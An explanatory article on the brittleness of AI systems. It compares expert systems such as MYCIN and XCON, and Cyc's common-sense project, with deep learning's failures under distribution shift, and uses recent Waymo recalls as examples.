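# The brittleness of deep learning and the comparison with the collapse of symbolic AI

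## What brittleness means

In artificial intelligence (AI), brittleness is a system's tendency to fail abruptly, often with no sign that it has failed, when it meets a case that its builders or training data did not cover. In the 1980s, AI researchers used the word for expert systems, programs that applied rules from human specialists to a narrow field such as diagnosing infections. Researchers now also use it for deep learning, the technique behind chatbots, image recognition and much of the software in self-driving cars.

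In the 1980s, a computer program diagnosed AI researcher Doug Lenat's Chevrolet with measles. Lenat loved telling the story because it showed how little common sense computers had, according to his obituary in Stanford Magazine, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023).

In April and May 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis, whose software relies heavily on deep learning, drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

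### Written rules and learned weights

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and reasons by manipulating them. It dominated the field until statistical methods and neural networks rose in the 1990s and 2000s, according to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021). Expert systems were its commercial form. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote down what they heard as if-then statements called production rules. A separate piece of software, the inference engine, tests a rule's condition against the facts the program holds. If they match, it carries out the rule's action; otherwise, it tries another rule. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) describes this separation of rules from engine as a key aspect of the design.

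In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from the mid-1980s, Lenat gave a rule of this kind: if the doctor asks the patient "do you have X?" and the patient answers yes, conclude that the patient has X. The rule works well for headaches and stomach pains. It fails when X is a history of insanity in the family and the patient lies about it, so whoever maintains the system adds an "unless" clause, and later another. The program could not have detected the problem, because "doctor" and "patient" are only tokens that the engine moves around.

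A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic and contains no such sentences. An image enters as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces an answer. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers on large amounts of data. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answer with the right one, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The algorithm repeats this over many examples, and nobody has to write down what a construction zone looks like.

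An engineer who suspects a bad rule can find it and read it, but Senator considers a neural network's weights difficult, if not impossible, for people to examine. The advantage of readable rules is limited, because reading a rule doesn't necessarily show what it leaves out. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems*, at the height of the boom, that the explicit knowledge in expert systems often did not specify its own limitations.

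Many products also mix the two approaches, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure. In April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio detected a flooded road, slowed down and drove on, and the water washed it into a creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). The American road safety regulator described the general defect by saying that on faster roads the cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping (quoted in ABC7 News, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*). The decision to keep driving after detecting water can come from a learned network, a hand-written rule or some combination, and the car's outward behaviour does not reveal which.

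### McCarthy's definition

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", explained what brittleness means in his lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He wrote that expert systems perform impressively in their specialised domains but lack knowledge that almost every human has, which makes them brittle. They are hard to extend beyond the job their designers had in mind, and most of them "don't recognize their own limitations".

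A system can fail on an unfamiliar input and still alert the user. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, replied "unrecognized response" when a user named a bacterium that was new to it. Someone would have had to extend the program to handle that case, but at least the physician knew the program couldn't. A system that gives no warning is worse for the user, because an answer beyond its limits looks like any other.

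Lenat had a joke about this: ask MYCIN to help treat a broken bicycle, and it will tell you which kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely has. The joke rests on a structural fact, which is that a program whose only outputs are diagnoses can only diagnose. Ordinary image classifiers have the same structure. For each category k in its training data, the network's last layer produces a score zₖ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

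pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities a classification network assigns to its categories always add up to one. If the only categories are cats and dogs and someone submits a photograph of a bicycle, the network has to divide all the probability between cat and dog, and it may well put 98 percent on one of them. Engineers can treat a low top probability as a warning sign, but the formula doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar input will produce one.

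Later writers kept McCarthy's word but changed its meaning slightly. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted his definition but more broadly called software brittle when it faces problems its builders did not foresee. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, describe brittleness as a system's failure to produce reasonable outcomes, or sometimes any outcome, just beyond the boundaries of its expertise. They say it affects systems trained on large amounts of data just as much as it did expert systems. Mitchell, writing about deep learning, describes it as unpredictable errors in situations that differ from the training data.

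These newer definitions no longer include the difficulty of extending a system, which matters when comparing the two technologies. Both might fail suddenly at the limits of what they cover, yet differ greatly in how hard they are to extend. Extending an expert system meant conducting more interviews and writing more rules, while extending a neural network usually means collecting more examples and doing more training, which may be easy or extremely hard depending on how rare the examples are.

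### The training distribution and how it shifts

An expert system's limits were roughly those of the scope its designers had in mind. A learned system's limits are harder to define, and researchers describe them with terms from statistics. The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases that supplied a model's training data. In this distribution, P(x, y) is the probability of meeting an input x together with the right answer y. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the average error small over examples from P(x, y). Developers then measure accuracy on examples held back from training, and normally publish that figure.

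Using the published test score to predict accuracy on future cases assumes that each new case is drawn independently from the same P(x, y). If that assumption holds, a model that gets 950 of 1,000 held-back cases right has a true accuracy within about one and a half percentage points of 95 percent, at the usual level of statistical confidence. If it fails, the test score is no guarantee of accuracy on new cases. Holding back more examples from the same collection does not help, because they have the same gaps. For example, if nobody photographed a closed freeway ramp, the test will not include one.

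Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) has changed.

Sometimes only the inputs change, which is usually called covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the relation between a given input and its right answer, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a phone app that learned to identify trees from summer photographs will receive pictures of bare branches in November, though a botanist would still give the same answer for any given picture.

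Label shift is a change in how common each answer is. An imaginary program flags 90 percent of patients who have influenza and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who do not. In January, when half the coughing patients at a clinic have influenza, 90 percent of the program's flags are correct. In July, only 2 percent of them have it. Among every hundred patients, the program now flags, on average, 1.8 who are ill and 9.8 who are not, so only about 16 percent of its flags are correct. Influenza looks the same as it did in January and the program has not changed, but a clinic that relied on the January figure would greatly overestimate how often a flag is correct.

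The correct answer can also change while the input stays the same, which is called concept shift. A model trained to predict house prices from 2019 sales will undervalue a three-bedroom house after the market rises, even if the house and street haven't changed. The model has to be trained on newer sales, since more sales from 2019 would not correct the error.

In practice, several kinds of shift usually occur together. When a hospital starts using a model from another city, the scanners, the mix of diseases and local diagnostic habits may all differ. Not every shift produces brittleness, and some models lose only a point or two of accuracy under a change that would ruin others. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when conditions change.

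### Errors of other kinds

People often call an AI system brittle when they mean only that it got something wrong. Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a weapons detection system at Kenwood High School flagged a student's empty Doritos bag as a possible firearm, and that armed police handcuffed the student after confusion among administrators. The mistake was alarming, but on the reported facts it looks like ordinary error. Such a detector has to handle teenagers with snacks every day, and any detector that works from uncertain evidence will raise some false alarms within its normal range. To show brittleness, one would need evidence that the false alarms cluster in some type of scene that the training images lacked.

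Low capability is different again, since it shows up even on cases that the training data covered completely. The perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks from the late 1950s, is an example. In its simplest form, with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is "exclusive or", which means outputting 1 only when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The training data can include all four possible cases, so failure here isn't brittleness, but no values of w₁, w₂ and b get all four right. To get the two single-input cases right, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is positive too. To output 0 when both inputs are 0, b must be zero or negative. Subtracting b from the positive sum therefore leaves w₁ + w₂ + b positive, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Marvin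 Minsky and Seymour Papert published this kind of limitation in 1969, and adding a layer to the network removes it.

Another form of brittleness is inconsistency between runs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and, in its usual settings, picks among them partly at random. A model asked the same arithmetic question ten times might be right eight times. The question is identical each time, so a shift in the input can't explain the errors. Reliability means succeeding every time, across repeated runs and small variations of a task. A typical expert system, by contrast, produced the same wrong answer every time from the same facts and rules. The distinction between inconsistency and shift is less clear when someone rewords the question slightly, because a rewording is both another attempt and a small change in the input.

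### AI winters

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. The phrase was already in use in 1984, when Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, described a worst case to a conference panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). In his scenario, the American military's big computing programme collapses within five years because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". Every startup goes under, "you can't get money for anything connected with AI", and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott did not think this very likely.

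Senator dates one AI winter from the mid-1970s to 1980 and another from the late 1980s, after the expert systems boom, to the mid-1990s. In these winters, research money dries up, companies shut down their pilot projects, and grant applicants avoid the term AI. Mitchell, who finished a doctorate in 1990, was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

All of this concerns money and reputation, which don't always reflect how well the technology works. A brittle product may sell for years, and people may keep using a useful technique through an AI winter under another name.

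Critics who compare deep learning with expert systems claim that both are brittle in much the same way, and that the deep learning boom may therefore also end in an industry collapse and another AI winter. Whether they are right matters to investors and research funders, and to the hospitals, carmakers and public agencies that now rely on deep learning.

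## How expert systems reasoned and why they failed outside their scope

Early AI researchers wanted a program that could reason about anything. It would take in a collection of facts and search through possible sequences of steps until it reached a goal. But the number of sequences grows too fast. With ten options at each step, a six-step plan has a million versions and a twelve-step plan has a trillion. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history of the period in Communications of the ACM, some researchers responded in the late 1960s and 1970s by restricting the world a program had to deal with, while others worked on supplying programs with knowledge.

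### SHRDLU's table of blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, the most famous of the small-world programs, for his 1971 MIT thesis. Its world was a simulated table of coloured blocks and a robot arm that moved them. Users typed questions and commands in English. SHRDLU could work out what a pronoun referred to, flag an ambiguous question and answer questions about its own earlier actions. It could also answer whether any object was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the object supporting it.

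Winograd could write a single piece of code for each verb because verbs had so few meanings in a world of blocks on a table. "Put" meant moving a block somewhere. Code for moving blocks doesn't help a program interpret phrases like "put off a meeting" or "put up with a neighbour".

Other researchers expected SHRDLU's techniques to lead to programs that understood language in general, but they never did. Winograd later described the famous dialogue as carefully scripted and said the program was never robust enough to work reliably even within its own domain. SHRDLU is therefore weaker evidence that a program could succeed in a tiny world than textbooks suggest.

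### DENDRAL and the turn to knowledge

In 1965, Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules. Its main evidence came from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and measures the masses of the fragments. DENDRAL first looked for patterns in the data that pointed to particular groups of atoms. It then generated the molecular structures consistent with those groups, predicted what data each structure would produce, and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the measurements.

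In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) gave an example of how much a little extra knowledge could help. For one molecule, the rules about mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. Adding some simple rules for interpreting data from a different instrument left only the correct one, even though the search method was the same.

Feigenbaum concluded that general problem-solving methods were too weak to be the basis of a system, and that people also relied on specialized knowledge. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. His slogan was "in the knowledge is the power". This approach already limited DENDRAL, which matched expert chemists at interpreting instrument data only for the few families of molecules whose rules the group had given it.

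### Inside MYCIN

MYCIN, the medical program McCarthy used to illustrate brittleness, came out of the same Stanford group in the 1970s. Edward Shortliffe developed it as a doctoral project with infectious disease specialists. It recommended antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the microbe responsible. The original version had 200 rules, which grew to almost 500 by 1978.

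These rules, together with some tables of facts, made up the knowledge base. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule: if a microbe is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is a *Bacteroides*. The builders meant each rule to make sense on its own as a piece of medical knowledge, so that a specialist could read and correct it without changing the others.

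MYCIN's inference engine contained no medical knowledge. Feigenbaum's group showed this by replacing the program's infection rules with 55 rules about lung disease. On 150 new cases, the resulting program, PUFF, agreed with an expert about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly the group counted agreement. Keeping the engine separate from the rules made it convenient to build a second program, but it also meant that the engine had only the rules to apply when a case was unusual.

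MYCIN's engine used backward chaining, starting from a goal and looking for rules that could establish it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* traces the opening of a consultation. The top rule is roughly that if the patient has a microbe that needs treatment, MYCIN should list the drugs that may work and choose the best. To test that condition, the engine retrieves the rules for determining which microbes need treatment. One of them applies to microbes associated with significant disease, so the engine looks for a rule to establish whether this microbe is significant. It finds one under which a microbe from a normally sterile part of the body probably is. Applying that rule requires the source of the sample, which no rule can work out, so MYCIN prompts the doctor for it.

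If the doctor types "blood", the engine can go back up the chain of rules. Blood is normally sterile, so the microbe is probably significant and may need treatment. The engine then moves on to the other facts the rules require, such as the microbe's identity.

MYCIN requested laboratory results directly from the doctor. For matters of judgement, such as whether a microbe had merely contaminated the sample, it tried its rules first and prompted the doctor only if they gave no answer. The doctor could type WHY in response to a question to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the rule that had made that one necessary.

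MYCIN's questions came from its rules, so it asked only about what the rules covered. Doctors couldn't easily make up for this, because users could not interrupt to volunteer information. *Major Lessons from This Work*, written by MYCIN's builders, lists this as the main disadvantage of backward chaining.

### Certainty factors

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to every fact and every rule, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Zero meant there was no evidence or the evidence was evenly balanced.

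A rule could be only as strong as its weakest condition. Suppose a rule says that an aerobic, gram-negative rod is probably a member of the Enterobacteriaceae family, with a certainty of 0.8. The doctor is sure about the stain (1.0), fairly sure about the shape (0.8) and less sure that the microbe is aerobic (0.6). The engine takes the lowest of these three numbers and multiplies it by the rule's own certainty:

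0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

When two rules supported the same conclusion, the engine combined them. If X is the certainty so far and Y is what the new rule contributes, the updated certainty Z is:

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

For example, the *Bacteroides* rule contributes 0.6 if the doctor is certain of all its conditions. Suppose that another rule, based on where the infection entered the body, supports *Bacteroides* at 0.5. The combined certainty is:

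0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The existing evidence gave a certainty of 0.6, which was 0.4 short of full certainty, and the new rule closed half of that gap, raising the total to 0.8. The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) is also 0.8. The total never passes 1, however much supporting evidence accumulates.

This formula works best when each rule contributes separate evidence. If two rules rely on the same laboratory finding, MYCIN counts that finding twice. Many weak clues can also add up to apparent near-certainty. For example, thirteen rules contributing 0.3 each bring the total above 0.99. The builders acknowledged both problems and conceded that their attempt to justify the method with probability theory was flawed. These flaws seem to have mattered less in practice than one might expect. The builders found that MYCIN's performance did not depend on precise values,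 so it made little difference whether a specialist gave a rule 0.7 or 0.8.

A certainty factor of 0.8 for one of the 120 microbes on MYCIN's list measures how strongly the rules support identifying that microbe, but not whether the rules are suitable for the patient.

### MYCIN against the specialists

The builders' early attempts to test MYCIN were discouraging. They recount in *The Problem of Evaluation* that specialists approved of about 75 percent of its advice on blood infections. Nobody knew whether this was a poor score, because nobody had asked the same specialists to grade human doctors. The specialists also knew they were assessing a computer, and there was evidence that this made them stricter.

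Yu, Fagan and colleagues fixed both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The selection had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The researchers ran a written summary of each case through MYCIN and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

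Eight specialists from other institutions then graded all 100 prescriptions without knowing who wrote each one or that any came from a computer. They rated a prescription acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most graders approved, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
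| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, too few to show that it was better. In the three cases where it did not win the approval of a majority of graders, it had prescribed penicillin alone. Graders who objected generally wanted a combination of drugs until the laboratory had identified the microbe. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. Neither it nor the doctors who had treated the patients missed a treatable microbe, but the doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

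Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small sample. Still, the study was a much fairer test than SHRDLU's scripted dialogue, and it is good evidence that a few hundred rules could match specialists at a narrow task. But every patient had meningitis, a disease the builders had written rules for, so the study did not test what MYCIN would do with a patient who had something else.

### Two weeks of tetracycline

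When McCarthy told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy presumed that this would kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the treatment ended. Cholera damages the intestines, and the resulting fluid loss is often what kills the patient.

The way MYCIN chose drugs explains the mistake. For each microbe, it had a rule listing suitable drugs and the probability that each would work against a laboratory sample of the microbe. MYCIN picked a promising drug from the list and checked for reasons not to give it, such as an allergy. This procedure finds a drug that is likely to kill the bacteria. In most of the cases the builders had in mind, giving such a drug was also a good way to help the patient. That is not true of cholera, and nothing in the procedure could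 detect the difference.

Even the probabilities had a limited scope. They came from Stanford Hospital's laboratory, and Shortliffe noted that another hospital might want to substitute its own, since antibiotic resistance varies from place to place.

MYCIN did have ways to detect problems. It compared each typed answer with a list of expected answers, then with a dictionary of synonyms, and then tried correcting the spelling. In one sample consultation, it changed "BLOD" to "BLOOD". If all of these failed, it displayed "unrecognized response" and repeated the question, which is why it gave that message for a newly discovered bacterium. *Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981) reports that MYCIN could also warn that too many facts were missing for a reliable conclusion.

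Both checks test for gaps in the input, and the cholera case had none. The bacterium's name was on MYCIN's list and there was a drug to go with it, so the consultation ran normally to the end.

### Why the rules could not reveal their own limits

McCarthy traced the problem to what he called the program's ontology, the set of things it can hold information about. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. MYCIN stored facts about the current patient, such as age and allergies, but its rules could not compare patients or reason about them in general. It could not store the sentence "This patient will die before the treatment ends", so it could not check a recommendation against that possibility.

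McCarthy added in *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of the same 1984 lecture, that MYCIN could not predict the effects of its advice. A doctor could not ask it what would happen if the patient took penicillin. The specialists who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but only their conclusions went into the program.

Bobrow and colleagues called such systems "shallow". MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases and diseases to drugs without any model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. For example, doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it can permanently stain their developing teeth. A doctor who knows this reason can see that stained teeth are acceptable if no other drug will save the child's life. A program that has only the rule "if the patient is a young child, do not give tetracycline" has no basis for making an exception.

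MYCIN's rules also did not distinguish between different kinds of knowledge. Its builders gave several examples of associations that the engine would treat the same way. One was that streptomycin can cause deafness, a causal fact that should hold in any hospital. Another was that left-handed people had caught more than their share of *E. coli* infections at one institution, which would be a coincidence and should not be expected elsewhere. Someone who knows which kind of association a rule rests on can guess where it will stop working, but MYCIN's format left that information out.

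Adding a rule about replacing fluids would fix the cholera case, but, as with Lenat's "unless" clauses, another exception would follow. McCarthy doubted that production rules could ever represent common sense adequately, because each one ties a fact to a single use. His example was the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. People use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one and to explain one they have heard. They can also work out that an intruder who steps on gravel will wake the dog.

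People also manage exceptions without listing them all in advance. In McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning*, from the same lecture, a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top. A judge would side with the customer, since birds fly. But if the builder includes a top and the customer refuses to pay the full price because the bird is a penguin, the judge would side with the builder. Everyone assumes the normal case, and whoever knows about an exception is expected to mention it. This convention breaks down with MYCIN because a doctor who knew the fact that made a case abnormal had no way to mention it during the consultation unless one of the rules called for it.

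Some researchers did build programs that reasoned from underlying principles. Bobrow and colleagues describe one, Sophie, that could work out how a physical device should behave and use the same knowledge to suggest which part had broken. In 1986, they judged such programs too slow for most practical work. McCarthy pointed out a further obstacle in medicine, where several things happen at once. A cholera patient, for example, loses fluid while an antibiotic kills the bacteria. He considered finding a convenient way to express everyday knowledge about simultaneous events a major unsolved problem.

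The people who built expert systems knew about these limits. In 1981, Buchanan, one of MYCIN's developers, listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among the technology's current characteristics. The builders advised using their methods only for problems with a "closed world", where a limited vocabulary can describe every case. This advice is sensible, but a person still has to decide whether each new case belongs to the closed world.

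### The doctor's share of the work

McCarthy wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had some and understood the program's limitations. A physician would presumably know that cholera patients need more than an antibiotic, and would look elsewhere for the rest of the treatment. When an audience member pressed him on whether MYCIN itself needed common sense, he replied that this was "not clear".

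The cholera case is therefore good evidence of how MYCIN could fail, but we can't infer much from it about how often the program would have harmed anyone. McCarthy picked the case to expose a weakness, and no hospital ever put the program into routine use. The builders had planned to try it on the wards but never did, and they retired its infectious disease rules in 1978 despite the good test results. Yu and colleagues had noted that their study left open whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible.

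McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers, and they disagreed. Some said it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limitations. McCarthy was not fully convinced, and suspected that this view came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots. Others approved of the idea as long as someone kept the program up to date with new tests, diagnoses and antibiotics. McCarthy gave the example of Legionnaires' disease, since doctors came to understand the disease and the bacterium that causes it only after MYCIN was finished.

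## The cost of keeping rules current and the attempts at a cure

MYCIN never went into routine use, so nobody had to keep its rules up to date. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, had to update the rules of XCON year after year. XCON was an expert system that worked out how to assemble the company's computers. Digital let customers pick their own components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11/780 had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables. For every order, someone had to check that nothing was missing and decide where each part went. Digital had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for this job.

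John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who described the AI winter scenario) began working on the problem in December 1978. He called his program R1, and Digital's production version became known as XCON.

### How XCON configured a computer

XCON used forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and applies whichever rules match them, whereas MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. McDermott describes the cycle in *R1* (1980). A working memory holds the customer's order and the partly finished configuration. The inference engine finds all the rules whose conditions match this memory, picks one and carries out its action, which changes the memory and therefore which rules match. The cycle repeats until there is nothing left to do. For example, one rule applies when there is an unassigned disk drive with two ports and two unused controllers of the right type,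 and it connects the drive to both controllers.

On average, three rules could follow any given rule, so the number of possible sequences was enormous. XCON avoided searching through them because its rules had very specific conditions. With one exception, the program could apply any rule that matched without having to undo it later. An average order took about 1,000 steps and two and a half minutes of computing.

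The first release had 480 configuration rules and about 300 general rules that XCON needed to use them. According to McDermott's longer April 1980 report, also titled *R1*, 96 of the 480 determined when to begin a subtask and 384 extended a partial configuration. A separate database listed about eight properties for each of 420 components.

Collecting those rules was an example of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the slow and costly work of turning people's expertise into rules. Much of what the program needed was not in any manual. Digital's experts could describe the main stages of the job, but they recalled many details only when they saw XCON make a mistake. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott recalls that a prototype with about 250 rules could handle simple orders by April 1979. Five months later it had about 750, so special situations had required twice as much knowledge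 as the basic task. For two subtasks, he wrote the knowledge as fixed procedures because the experts swore that they had told him everything, but the experts turned out to be wrong.

In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital expected the program to get at least 90 percent of orders right soon afterwards. From May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. Some of these were false alarms or came from typing errors in the order. Wrong or missing rules accounted for about two-fifths of the reports, or roughly 16 percent of all orders. McDermott attributed the problems to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders by the time it passed its test.

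XCON did improve, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. *Communications of the ACM* reports savings of more than $40 million a year, but that was Digital's own claim and covered XCON and a related system together.

### Half the rules changed every year

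Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. Soloway and his colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but said the system was becoming harder to change.

XCON mostly gave good answers, unlike MYCIN when it advised on cholera. But Digital kept changing its products, and a correct rule could become wrong when a new cabinet or disk drive went on sale.

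People's demands on the program also changed. In July 1980, a manager at one of Digital's plants complained that XCON added the missing parts to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, since this was one of the main reasons for building it. But when the plant received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could while someone contacted the customer, and a diagram that included the added parts didn't help with that. XCON was changed to configure such orders twice, which took about 50 more rules. Special layouts for large customers took another 100 rules, and floor plans took 100 more.

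AT&T had a similar problem to Digital's. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a program like XCON for AT&T's telephone network equipment. Knowledge about some of the products changed almost as fast as the knowledge in XCON, and the engineers couldn't control when the changes came. A program that couldn't handle a new product was of little use for selling it.

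### Why one change disturbed other rules

McDermott wrote in April 1980 that refining and extending a rule-based system was "quite easy". Each rule stated when it applied, so in principle an engineer could add one without changing the others. In practice, a rule's effect also depended on which other rules matched at the same time.

When several rules matched, the inference engine favoured special cases. If one rule used all the facts that another used and at least one more, the engine applied the more specific rule first. Consider a simplified example with two rules:

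- **Rule A:** if there is an unassigned disk drive and a free controller, connect them.
- **Rule B:** if there is an unassigned disk drive with two ports and there are two free controllers, connect the drive to both.

Both rules match a two-port drive, and B goes first because it uses the same drive and controller as A plus a second controller. Suppose Digital then introduces a smaller cabinet, and an engineer adds a condition to A that the cabinet must have enough room. Rule A now uses a fact about the cabinet that B does not, so B no longer counts as a special case of A. The engine has to break the tie in some other way and may choose A. The two-port drive then gets only one controller, and B never applies because the drive is no longer unassigned. The engineer has broken B without editing it, through a change to A that looks sensible.

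XCON was also ill-equipped to catch such a mistake. McDermott had expected to need rules for detecting when a configuration was going wrong, but left them out because the program worked without them.

The rule base also became harder to read as it grew. In 1980, McDermott and three colleagues spent four months of labour rewriting the program in a newer version of its language. The new version did slightly more than the original with about 500 rules instead of 750. Some of the reduction came from features of the new language, but the team eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, finding generalizations and simplifying the program's strategies. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to produce a convoluted rule base, and that XCON would probably need rewriting again.

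Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, for this purpose, and its engineers began writing XCON's successor in it. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the upkeep of XCON a "nightmare" and attribute much of the difficulty to rules that did not specify their function. A rule might do part of the configuration, start the next subtask or make sure that some other rule ran first, and an engineer who misjudged its function could easily break something. Wright and colleagues report that Digital also divided the rules into modules because its products had become too complex for one person to maintain all the rules.

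Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME while the new version was still being built, so their paper is about its potential. Better organisation could make each edit safer and quicker but could not reduce the number of new products. Digital still had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems in 1989.

AT&T's team chose a language that kept facts about products separate from the procedures that used them and automatically flagged many contradictions. The team found that this helped greatly in keeping the program correct. Product experts could read the knowledge base themselves with a little help, but people still had to supply every change.

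### Falling back on general knowledge

Doug Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum thought that expert systems needed a much broader base of knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), they still maintained that competence at a difficult task comes mainly from specific knowledge about it, and they estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for many useful jobs. But they compared such a program to someone who walks off the edge of a high plateau, because it performs well within its specialty and fails abruptly outside it. People have limits too, but they are competent over a wider range and their performance declines more gradually beyond it.

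They explained the gentler fall with the breadth hypothesis, which holds that intelligent performance often requires a problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge or to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general principles of electronics or remember other products by the same manufacturer. If those don't help, the engineer can think of electricity as water and look for "leaks", switch the device off and on again, or hit it.

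In another of their examples, someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine in a factory. Most people would realize that the machine can still handle large parts, though small ones might fall through the hole. A typical factory scheduling program has no description of the base plate, because its builders left out everything the job did not normally require. For the same reason, Lenat and Feigenbaum did not expect connecting hundreds of expert systems to produce a broad one. Each system used its own simplified description of the world, and these descriptions were incompatible.

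They admitted that they had less evidence for the breadth hypothesis than for the importance of specific knowledge. They argued partly from language. To interpret "pen" as an enclosure in "the box is in the pen" and a writing instrument in "the ink is in the pen", a program needs information about the sizes of boxes and pens. They also cited Lenat's earlier discovery programs, AM and Eurisko, which made surprising finds and then stalled. Lenat blamed the small amount of knowledge the programs had started with.

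### How Cyc encoded common sense

Lenat had begun building the broad knowledge base in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Texas. He called it Cyc, from "encyclopedia", although its main purpose was to record what encyclopedias leave out because readers already know it.

Lenat and colleagues started with a short article on coke, the fuel. They first recorded what was in the article using frames, which are records that each describe one concept with labelled slots. The frame for coke had slots for its colour (gray), its hardness (high) and the process that uses it (smelting). They then moved each fact to the most general frame for which it was true. For example, most of what they had written about irrigation applied to transporting things in general, so they moved it there, where the frames for rain and evaporation could use it too.

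The team then wrote down what the article took for granted. For example, the article did not explain why anyone would turn coal into coke, or use coke and ore to make metal. The reader has to know that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the materials. The team also recorded what a reader would infer between sentences, and tested Cyc with questions that any reader of the article should be able to answer.

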